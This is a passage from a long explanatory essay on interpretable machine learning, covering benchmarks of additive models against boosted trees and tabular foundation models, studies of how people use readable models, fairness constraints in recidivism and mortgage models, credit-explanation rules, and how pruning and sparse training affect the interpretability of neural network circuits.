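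| Model | Elo rating | Error the best model would remove |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

By these ratings, an EBM should beat CatBoost on about 24% of data sets and a linear model on about 90%. For yes-or-no outcomes, Erickson and colleagues define the error as 1 minus the AUC, so if an EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on a data set where the average figures applied, the best model would have about 0.83 and CatBoost about 0.815. Additive models therefore lose some accuracy on typical tables, but much less than linear models do. They also rank slightly above random forests, which Breiman had given an A+ for prediction.

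With default settings, the EBM (1202) was level with LightGBM (1206), slightly behind XGBoost (1229), and well behind CatBoost (1432). Much of the boosted trees' advantage over the EBM therefore came from tuning, except in CatBoost's case. The experiment favoured the EBM in two ways. Its training could run past the one-hour limit applied to other models, although this affected only a small share of the runs. The version in the table also averages the predictions of many EBMs, so someone interpreting it would have several sets of graphs to read instead of one.

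Erickson and colleagues took each data set as it was, and they say that constructing better features could change the ranking. This limitation bears directly on Rudin's argument, because their benchmark measures how much accuracy an additive model loses on a fixed table but doesn't test whether a team that could read its model would have built a better table.

### Which readable model to choose

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the largest study of which kind of readable model to use, with 137 data sets for predicting quantities and 79 for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second. They count these as 16 methods, but four appear in both groups, so only 12 are different. They capped decision trees at six levels and made up to 50 attempts to find good settings for each method.

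When the task was to predict a quantity, the models ranked in a clear order, with EBMs first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came next, along with an additive neural network and a lasso that could use products and powers of the features. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. The plain lasso used fewer features than ordinary linear regression and was not significantly less accurate.

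For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs did slightly better than the other methods, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another within each outcome, did clearly worst. The researchers could not reliably rank the rest. They tried to predict which method would do best from properties of the data, such as the number of cases, the balance of outcomes and how much the two outcomes overlapped. This worked fairly well when the outcome was a quantity but failed when it was yes or no. They found the same with the Brier score, so their measure of accuracy does not explain the failure. Someone building a model for decisions like bail or lending therefore has little choice but to try several readable models and compare them.

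The study also compared ordinary decision trees with GOSDT's optimal ones. The optimal trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but took roughly 100 times as long to train. The researchers call this an "interpretability tax". The extra training time will matter little to many users, such as a bank that retrains a model twice a year.

In a second round, the researchers made the test cases differ from the training cases, for instance by withholding a quarter of the range of outcomes during training. EBMs, symbolic regression and the additive network still ranked highest for predicting quantities, while decision trees and the expanded lasso dropped in the ranking, so a model that is easy to read does not necessarily perform best when conditions change.

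These results do not settle the dispute over accuracy, because the study included no boosted trees, random forests or ordinary neural networks. Even if several readable models are equally accurate, a black box may be more accurate than all of them.

### A stronger black box for tables

Tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate black boxes for tables. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. The user gives it a complete table of past cases with their outcomes, plus the new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training on that table. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model of this kind with 220 million parameters that accepts up to a million rows.

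On TabArena's 51 data sets, Prior Labs gives its model an Elo rating of 1866 and CatBoost one of 1394, which implies that its model should beat CatBoost about 94% of the time. Other developers also rank a foundation model above CatBoost. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives the foundation model TabICLv2 a rating of 1651, CatBoost 1468 and linear models 1033. Ratings from different tables can't be combined, because they depend on which models are compared, and Prior Labs' table has no additive model. But EBMs were well behind CatBoost in 2025, and CatBoost is now well behind the foundation models, so the gap between the most accurate readable model and the most accurate model of any kind has almost certainly widened since Rudin wrote.

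How much that matters varies with the problem. TabArena's measure of removable error can make tiny differences look large. Prior Labs cites a data set on Polish bankruptcies where leading models have an AUC above 0.997. Improving from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the remaining error but would change few decisions.

The benchmark is also easier than real use because its test cases come from the same source and period as its training cases. A hospital may need predictions for patients at a new site, and a lender always needs them for later years. Earlier foundation models did worse than well-tuned conventional models when the test data differed from the training data in such ways. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on such data for tables with up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned neural networks still do better when larger tables are included. Those tests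 don't show how an additive model would have done.

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found signs of orderly intermediate steps inside one of these networks, but describes current understanding of how they reach their predictions as very limited. This is a serious drawback for a lender that must give reasons for each refusal.

Foundation models can help build readable models, however. Jia and colleagues' TabDistill uses one to choose pairs of features for an EBM. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which reads a table and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The network that produces the curves is opaque, but the resulting model is still readable because the curves contain the whole calculation behind each prediction.

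A builder can measure how much accuracy a simpler model loses before taking a side. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with a linear model or a decision tree, moving on to an additive model, and only then trying something more complex, while checking how much accuracy each step adds. A foundation model is a convenient last step because it needs little tuning. Rudin herself accepts black boxes as a baseline for how accurate a model could be. If the additive model comes within half a point of AUC of the foundation model, the case for the black box is weak. If it is five points behind, the builder can look for a missing feature or interaction, and will know how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable model.

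### Why images and text are different

Results on tables are weak evidence about images and text. Each column of a table records something that someone chose to measure, so people have already done much of the work of defining meaningful features. A photograph provides only the brightness of its pixels. An additive model would need a curve for each pixel, and moving the camera slightly would change nearly every input even if the photograph still showed the same bird. Words have meanings, but these depend on the words around them. In a film review, "bad" counts against the film unless it is part of a phrase such as "not bad at all", which is praise.

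The theory also gives little reason to expect simple models to match complex ones on images. The Rashomon argument applies only if a simple model's predictions stay close to those of the best complex one, and no short list of rules about pixels predicts nearly as well as a good image network. The argument from noise gives little support either, because people usually agree on what a clear photograph shows.

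Concept bottlenecks get around this by first turning the image into a small table of named concepts, so their results depend on the quality of that table. They matched an ordinary network on knee x-rays, where radiologists already used the concepts, but yes-or-no concepts failed on PartImageNet because the dataset had far too few of them to tell its categories apart. Rudin's claim may therefore extend to images in fields where experts already know what to look for.

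### Whether people do better with a readable model

Much of the argument for readable models assumes that they help people. In the best examples, those people were builders or specialists with time to study the model, like the team that corrected the New York grid data or the physician who edited the pneumonia curves. Experiments have been less encouraging for users like loan officers or judges, who see one prediction at a time.

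Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2021, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers varied the number of features the model used (two or eight) and whether participants could see its calculation or only its output. The models' predictions were otherwise the same, so any difference in people's performance had to come from the presentation. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevented them from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

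They measured three things:

- *Simulation*: how closely people could guess what the model would predict. People who saw the calculation of the two-feature model did best, as expected.
- *Reliance*: how closely people's own estimates followed the model's predictions. Seeing a clear model with few features did not make people follow it more closely.
- *Error detection*: whether people noticed when the model was badly wrong, as it was for some apartments with an unusual layout. People who could see the calculation were worse at this than people who could not.

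The last result contradicts a common argument for transparency, that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded people. Someone checking that the weights and features add up to the stated price may not consider whether the model can handle a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

The participants were members of the public recruited online, with no special knowledge of property and nothing to lose from a bad estimate. An experienced estate agent might have noticed the odd apartments regardless of what the screen showed. The experiments also tested only linear models, so they don't show how people would fare with a rule list or a graph. Still, a two-feature linear model is about as simple as a model can be. If showing its workings can distract people from an obvious error, builders of more elaborate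 readable models can't assume that theirs will do better.

In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues compared black-box models with models that researchers call interpretable, in two areas of public policy, to see which people understood better. They used objective measures, such as whether people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important feature, and subjective ones, such as how well people felt they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which agrees with Rudin. But people did not understand the interpretable models better than the black boxes, and giving people more information about a model sometimes made them do worse on the objective tasks.

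A defender of readable models could reply that people can feel informed about a black box, or name its top feature, without knowing how it works. The explanation they saw might have been one of the unfaithful ones Rudin warns about, and their answers would then have been about the explanation rather than the model. That is a fair objection to using such tests to choose a model for a court, but it doesn't show that people will understand a model because its formula is short. In the study of CALM's bike-hire graphs, too, people got many questions wrong even with the simpler curves.

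The two kinds of evidence are compatible if a readable model helps mainly before anyone uses it. A hospital could have specialists spend a week checking the model's curves and correcting what looks wrong, then show doctors on the ward only the prediction, with a warning when a patient is unlike those in the training data. Neither group of researchers tested that arrangement on professionals making real decisions.

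## How practitioners combine the steps, since 2020

Practitioners can apply several of these techniques to the same model, and each step changes what the later ones can do. The data scientist Serg Masís works through an example of this on the Broward County data in *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, a 2021 textbook with a second edition in 2023. His example is a teaching exercise, so it is more useful for showing the decisions involved than as evidence that the method works.

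The exercise continues from an earlier chapter of the same book, in which a model's false positive rate for African American defendants was 1.87 times the rate for Caucasian defendants, close to the ratio of 1.9 in ProPublica's table. Masís also explained the prediction for one defendant with an anchor, which is a short rule that nearly always keeps the prediction the same, whatever the other features are. He then used a counterfactual, which is a small change to the features that would reverse the prediction. Race was a main feature in both explanations.

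Masís plans to reduce this bias by engineering better features, tuning many models, and constraining the best ones. He then checks their accuracy and fairness.

### Building knowledge into the features

Besides race, the most prominent features in the explanations were age, the number of earlier offences and the degree of the current charge. In *Placing guardrails with feature engineering*, Masís attributes the inconsistent effects of age and earlier offences to their uneven distributions. The degree of the charge was an unordered category, which also led to odd explanations. To address these problems, Masís suggests ordering categories, grouping values into ranges, and combining features.

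Ordering the charges from least to most serious allows a monotonic constraint, because a higher number then means a more serious charge. But someone has to decide whether a drug felony ranks above a violent misdemeanour, and a more serious charge doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk of rearrest.

Grouping ages into ranges stops a model from learning a special rule for the three defendants who are 71. It also discards detail, which lowered the pneumonia model's AUC by about 0.01. The builder should choose the ranges using only the training data.

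Combining two features can capture information that neither contains alone. For example, a builder might divide the number of earlier offences by the years since the defendant turned 18, which gives a 20-year-old with two offences a rate of 1 a year and a 50-year-old with eight a rate of 0.25. This rate may well measure recent behaviour better than the count does, but it can make later constraints less effective. An interaction constraint that keeps age apart from earlier offences achieves little if one feature already contains both. And if the builder constrains the rate but leaves the raw count in the model unconstrained, predicted risk can still fall as offences rise.

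By this stage of the first edition, Masís had balanced the data and believed the racial bias caused by the imbalance was gone. That seems too optimistic, because balancing changes how many cases of each kind the model is trained on but can't correct arrest records that reflect uneven policing.

### Tuning with class weights

Masís next tunes several kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, with different class weights and limits on overfitting. The code loads a program for Bayesian optimisation, a method of choosing which settings to try next based on the results so far. According to the chapter's introduction, regularised models are easier to interpret because they tend to have fewer features and interactions, though this hardly applies to boosted trees.

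In *Tuning models for interpretability*, Masís counts class weights among the settings that can improve fairness. A class weight makes errors on one outcome more expensive. If a missed rearrest costs w times as much as a false alarm and the true risk is p, a flexible model trained with the logistic loss will tend to predict

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 2, a defendant whose true risk is 40% gets a prediction of 0.8/1.4 = 57%. The prediction reaches 50% when the true risk is 1/(1 + w), or one third. So for such a model, the weight has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 50% to 33%. The builder also has to convert the predictions back before anyone reads them as probabilities.

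The weight is the same for every group, so it isn't designed to reduce the gap between groups, and a lower cut-off can widen it. When ProPublica counted COMPAS scores of 5 or more as higher risk, instead of 8 or more, the gap between black and white defendants' false positive rates doubled from 11 to 22 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates fell from about three to about two, so reporting only the ratio would make the lower cut-off look like an improvement.

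### Dropping race and choosing constraints

Masís removes race from the features before adding any constraints, but warns that the model may still be biased and expects the new features and the constraints to help. Accuracy on the test data may fall, partly because race affected the outcome through its interactions with other features.

The main constraint is a monotonic one on earlier offences. In a 2021 talk, *Mitigating Bias in ML Models with Constraints*, Masís said it was meant to ensure that defendants with the fewest earlier offences "aren't unfairly classified as high risk". It only partly achieves this. A first-time defendant of 19 can still get a higher score than a man of 45 with five earlier offences, because the two also differ in age. A court that wants no first-time defendant to be rated high risk needs a runtime guardrail, a separate rule that caps the score.

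The builder also has to choose the direction of each constraint. In a public notebook on credit default, the data scientist Patrick Hall takes the directions from each feature's correlation with the outcome. This is quick and can be automated, but a correlation doesn't hold the other features fixed, which was the problem with marital status in the Taiwanese data. Directions taken from the data also add no outside knowledge, so they can't correct a bias in the data. It is safer to write down a reason for each direction before looking at the correlation, and to investigate if the correlation points the other way.

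### What can go wrong in the comparison

Masís's final models differ from the first one in their features, class weights, settings and constraints, and they leave out race. Comparing only the first and final models can't show which change helped. To measure how much the constraints reduce accuracy, a practitioner has to train the same model on the same features with and without the constraints, and tune each version separately, as Koklev did.

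Choosing among constraints by their test results can also make the chosen model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a builder tests 20 versions of a model on the same 1,500 defendants, and all 20 are truly 66% accurate. Each result has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would on average look 2.3 points better than it is. Similar models make similar errors, so the real exaggeration would be smaller, but it could still hide a small loss of accuracy.

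Differences between groups are noisier. A fifth of ProPublica's file has about 360 black and 300 white defendants who were not rearrested. If their false positive rates are 45% and 23%, the 22-point gap has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a constraint that appears to narrow it by two points may have had no effect. The builder should choose the constraints on validation data and use the test set only once.

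Even a well-run test can reward the wrong thing. The US National Institute of Justice held a competition to predict which people on parole would reoffend. *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2022) describes an XGBoost entry that placed highly on both the Brier score and a measure that accounted for the difference in false positive rates between Black and White parolees. Andrew Wheeler, a member of the team, explained how in *New paper*: "we biased results to say no one was high risk".

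If nobody is above the cut-off, both groups have a false positive rate of zero and the gap disappears. Lowering forecasts to below the cut-off need not worsen the Brier score much. For a person with a true risk of 55%, lowering the forecast from 0.55 to 0.49 raises the expected squared error only from 0.2475 to 0.2511. But the label would no longer help a parole office decide whom to supervise most closely. The true positive rates would also be zero, so reporting them alongside the false positive rates would have exposed the problem.

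### The same approach with mortgages

In *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow* (2020), Gill, Hall and colleagues give fuller results for a similar procedure. They compared two ordinary models with constrained versions of each, explained the constrained ones, and tested them for discrimination.

One pair was boosted trees with and without monotonic constraints, whose directions came from domain knowledge. The other was an ordinary neural network and an "explainable" one with the form

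f(x) = μ + Σ γₖ hₖ(βₖ · x)

Each βₖ · x is a weighted sum of the features, and each hₖ is a small network that turns the sum into a curve. The model adds up these curves, as an additive model does, but each curve can depend on many features at once. A training penalty encourages sparse weights.

They used 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the true formula, and 200,000 American mortgages from 2018. The mortgage task was to predict from ten features which loans were high-priced, meaning that the annual rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above the estimate for similar loans.

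| Model | Simulated data, AUC | Mortgages, AUC | Mortgages, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.828 | 79.5% |
| Boosted trees with monotonic constraints | 0.842 | 0.814 | 76.5% |
| Neural network | 0.850 | 0.871 | 86.5% |
| Explainable neural network | 0.851 | 0.868 | 86.9% |

The monotonic constraints lowered the trees' AUC on the mortgages by 1.7%, a larger drop than on any of the consumer loans in Koklev's study. The explainable network lost almost no AUC. The accuracy figures are much less informative because few of the test loans were high-priced. The models' true and false positive rates imply that the share was only about 10%, so a model that called every loan ordinary would have been about 90% accurate, better than all four models.

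The network was harder to explain on the mortgage data than on the simulated data. On the simulated data, only five of its curves contributed much, and most of those depended on a few features each. On the mortgage data, the curves were mostly simple bent lines, but each depended on a fairly complicated combination of features. No single graph showed the effect of income, as one would in an explainable boosting machine.

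Gill and colleagues tested for discrimination with the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable predictions by another's. Here, a favourable prediction is that a loan is not high-priced. American employment guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

| Measure on the mortgage data | Monotonic trees | Explainable network |
|---|---|---|
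| False positive rate, Black borrowers | 31.5% | 29.5% |
| False positive rate, White borrowers | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| Ratio of those rates | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Adverse impact ratio, Black to White | 0.776 | 0.743 |
| False positive rate, women | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| False positive rate, men | 18.2% | 13.1% |
| Ratio of those rates | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Adverse impact ratio, women to men | 0.948 | 0.955 |

Both models have adverse impact ratios below 0.8 for Black borrowers and well above it for women. Choosing between them is harder, because a Black borrower with an ordinary loan would be slightly better off with the network, even though it looks less fair on both measures for race. The network wrongly flags fewer Black borrowers than the trees do, but it improves even more for White borrowers, so its ratio of false positive rates is worse. For women, the network has a slightly better adverse impact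 ratio, but the trees have a better ratio of false positive rates.

Gill and colleagues ran the fairness tests only on the constrained models, so the experiment can't show whether constraints help or harm fairness. They set the unconstrained models aside because they saw no convincing advantage in accuracy. That judgment is reasonable for the neural networks but more doubtful for the boosted trees.

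The outcome is also a problem because lenders set the price of each loan. If they had overcharged some Black borrowers, a model's warnings about those borrowers would count as true positives for correctly predicting the overcharge.

The two constrained models also weighted features differently. The trees relied most on the size of the loan relative to the property's value, followed by the borrower's debt relative to income. The network relied more evenly on several features, above all the property's value and the size of the loan. Gill and colleagues wanted their explanations to be usable in letters to rejected applicants, and the same applicant might get a letter with different reasons depending on which model the lender chose.

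### Who uses the explanations

Interviews suggest that most explanations never reach the people a model affects. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. The explanations these organisations used were mostly for engineers looking for faults in their own models. In a study published the same year, Sungsoo Ray Hong, Jessica Hullman and Enrico Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners and found that several groups asked for interpretability, including the people who build a model, the managers and subject experts who check it, and the people who use its output. An explanation that suits one of these groups may not help another.

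Engineers can also misread the tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues planted faults in a data set on income and watched 11 data scientists explore it, then surveyed 197 more. Some used SHAP and others used an additive model's graphs. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. People can misunderstand the additive model's graphs even though these are exact, unlike a post-hoc approximation.

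For a 2022 paper on the "disagreement problem", Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they do when two explanation methods give different answers. Most had faced this situation, and they tended to settle it with rules of thumb or by choosing the method they preferred.

All these samples are small or consist of volunteers, so they can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. They also provide little evidence of how much accuracy practitioners will give up. Gill and colleagues preferred the constrained models when the loss seemed small to them, without setting a limit in advance. Commercial credit products have used constraints for some time. Equifax's *Integrating statistical rigor and domain expertise with Responsible AI* (2025) describes the credit bureau's NeuroDecision Technology as the first patented monotonic neural algorithm.

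### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex their models are.

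The rule requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but it doesn't require an interpretable model. A lender can use a black-box model if it can reliably identify the factors that mattered in a decision. Disagreement between explanation methods about those factors is therefore a legal risk.

An interpretable model makes this easier but doesn't remove every choice. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. Suppose the points are:

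| Factor | This applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Late payments | 15 | 28 | 32 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 13 points short on late payments and 10 on debt, so late payments are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 17 and 25, so debt is the main reason. The main reason in the letter depends on the comparison even though anyone can follow this model completely. SHAP also measures contributions against a baseline, so a lender that uses it faces the same choice, though it may be hidden in the software's settings.

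### Bank guidance on model risk

When Masís and Gill and colleagues were writing, the main American guidance for banks on models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It covered all models, not only machine learning. It asked banks to document how a model works and why its design is sound, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. It also asked for "effective challenge", meaning review by people with enough independence and expertise to find the model's faults.

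SR 11-7 didn't require an interpretable model either. A reviewer can test a black box on later loans without following its calculations, but a list of constraints, with the reason for each, makes it much easier to judge whether a model's design is sound. The bank should also keep a record of the versions it rejected, because without one a reviewer can't tell whether the builder picked the best of 20 results on the test set.

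### European duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with some that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

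Neither article requires a model whose calculations a person can follow. A provider could try to comply by combining a black-box model with good instructions and post-hoc explanations, but it would have to show that these let users interpret the output properly.

Under the original 2024 text, these high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so the original date may change.

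European data protection law already gave people a right to information about automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A lender that had fully published its additive model would still have to explain to her, in words she could understand, how her details led to the result.

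## Neural networks with few connections, from pruning to sparse language models

A lender with an additive model can at least draw its explanations from graphs. A language model has billions of weights, each of its neurons connects to thousands of others, and most neurons respond to many unrelated things. Removing most of the connections might make such a network easier to understand, and engineers already prune networks to compress them. On current evidence, how well this works depends heavily on whether they remove the connections during training or after it.

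### Pruning a trained network

Magnitude pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero. A method called Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest results, so it would remove a weight of 0.5 on an input of about 1 before a weight of 0.1 on an input of about 20. After pruning, engineers often train the network a little longer to recover some accuracy.

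Pruning can greatly reduce accuracy. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports results for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B after pruning removed two of every four weights. The model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 70.6 to 56.8 with Wanda and to 39.3 with magnitude pruning.

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret by leaving only the parts that matter, makes it harder to interpret, or makes no difference until it harms accuracy. The study found the individual units of a pruned image network no easier to interpret. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) found no significant relationship between how heavily an image classifier was pruned and how interpretable it was. Its measure of interpretability is doubtful, however, because networks with extremely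 low accuracy could also get high scores.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, examined more than individual units. The main network was DeiT-III, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and is a transformer, the type of network most language models use. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and retrained it. Because retraining changes a network even without pruning, Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy. Zhang then compared the networks' weights, single neurons, maps of the pixels behind each prediction, and the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into more specific signals.

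It also covered circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one behaviour, here deciding whether a photograph belongs to a given category. Zhang looked for a small set of nodes (neurons, attention heads and similar units) that still reproduced the decision when every other node was fixed at its average value. Each circuit had to match the network's decisions, including its mistakes, because a circuit trained on the correct answers can follow rules that the network doesn't use. Zhang then compared circuits that matched their networks equally well, since a less faithful circuit can be smaller.

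| Measure | Original | Retrained only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well neurons single out a category | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Share of nodes in a category's circuit | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |

Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with strong internal connections. The circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. They didn't otherwise shrink. In a separate comparison, retraining alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning by 70% added another 0.58. The neurons became less specific, but the unpruned copy shows that retraining caused this. Zhang concludes that sparser or more modular weights are not evidence of simpler decisions. Even in the original network,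 the circuit for one category has about 11,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read.

The circuits seem to capture what each decision depends on. Pruning 70% of the weights with Wanda, without retraining, cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Putting back only the weights that pruning had removed from the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 categories, repairing the circuits this way undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. This helps explain why pruning harms some categories much more than others.

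Zhang tested only two closely related networks. In one check, Zhang replaced the removed nodes' values with values from other images instead of averages, and one of the pruned networks no longer had larger circuits than the original. The results are therefore good evidence that pruning doesn't simplify decisions, but weaker evidence that it complicates them.

Pruning can reverse what a circuit in a language model does. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a bag to" with the name that appears only once. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the neurons, all 26 heads were intact, but the ones that normally promote the right name now suppressed it, and the model chose correctly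 only 17.7% of the time. This version still had better perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, than one that had lost attention heads at random.

Pruning also affects some things a model has learned more than others. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that features that rarely respond survived pruning far better than those that respond often. This fits the earlier results on common and rare facts.

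### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small language models on Python code this way. They reasoned that an ordinary network, which they call dense, can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. A neuron with only a few connections has much less scope for this.

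Training repeats two steps:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

If a matrix may keep two non-zero weights and an update leaves it with 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, the last two become zero. A zeroed weight can return if an update makes it large enough to replace one of the two that were kept. At the start of training every weight may be non-zero, and the limit then tightens steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end. As with the SLIM point scores, this method limits the number of non-zero weights directly.

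To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow.

For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. Every node gets a switch, and a second round of training adjusts only the switches, to minimise

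task loss + k × number of nodes switched on

where k sets how heavily the search penalises size. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They measured the size of each circuit by its edges, the non-zero weights that connect its nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

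Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights worked when pruning didn't because a network trained under a limit can organise its computation around few connections, while pruning removes weights from a computation that developed without any limit. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training Zhang's image network with sparse weights from the start.

### How one circuit closes a quotation mark

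The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, so the model has to remember the opening mark across everything in between. It does this with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and then averages the tokens' "values", giving most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. The circuit works as follows:

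1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. The query is practically constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
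3. A positive value makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative value a single one.

The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think the small total suggests that people could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance, but they thought this was less likely for two more complicated circuits. They spent about a day interpreting each of the three circuits.

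One of the harder circuits determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head measures how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which predicts that the model will treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this error, and so do dense models of similar ability. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before it.

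### What sparse training costs

A sparser model with the same total number of weights has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model wider without allowing more non-zero weights improves both circuit size and prediction, because the same number of connections can go in more places. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that this is still a challenge.

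Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save almost no computing time. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

They therefore tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's at every stage. Training penalises conversion errors and requires a calculation that starts in one model and finishes in the other to give much the same next-token predictions as the dense model alone.

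A researcher can then change one understandable node in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. When Gao and colleagues switched the node for the type of quotation mark from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are only two examples, both in a four-layer model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models, extracting circuits from existing models and making training more efficient.

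### Whether the circuits are faithful

In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful, meaning that they work the way the full model does, and found several signs that they were not.

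One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when Leo went home," the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to switch off is therefore a kind of training, and can create a behaviour that the model didn't have.

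Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In the examples used to find the circuit, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a model could be right either by choosing the pronoun that fits the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't fit the second. Only the first rule works when both people are of the same sex. The full model was right for 81% of those sentences, so it must mostly have used that rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those runs produced circuits that used only the second rule and were almost always wrong when both people were of the same sex.

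Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the circuit.

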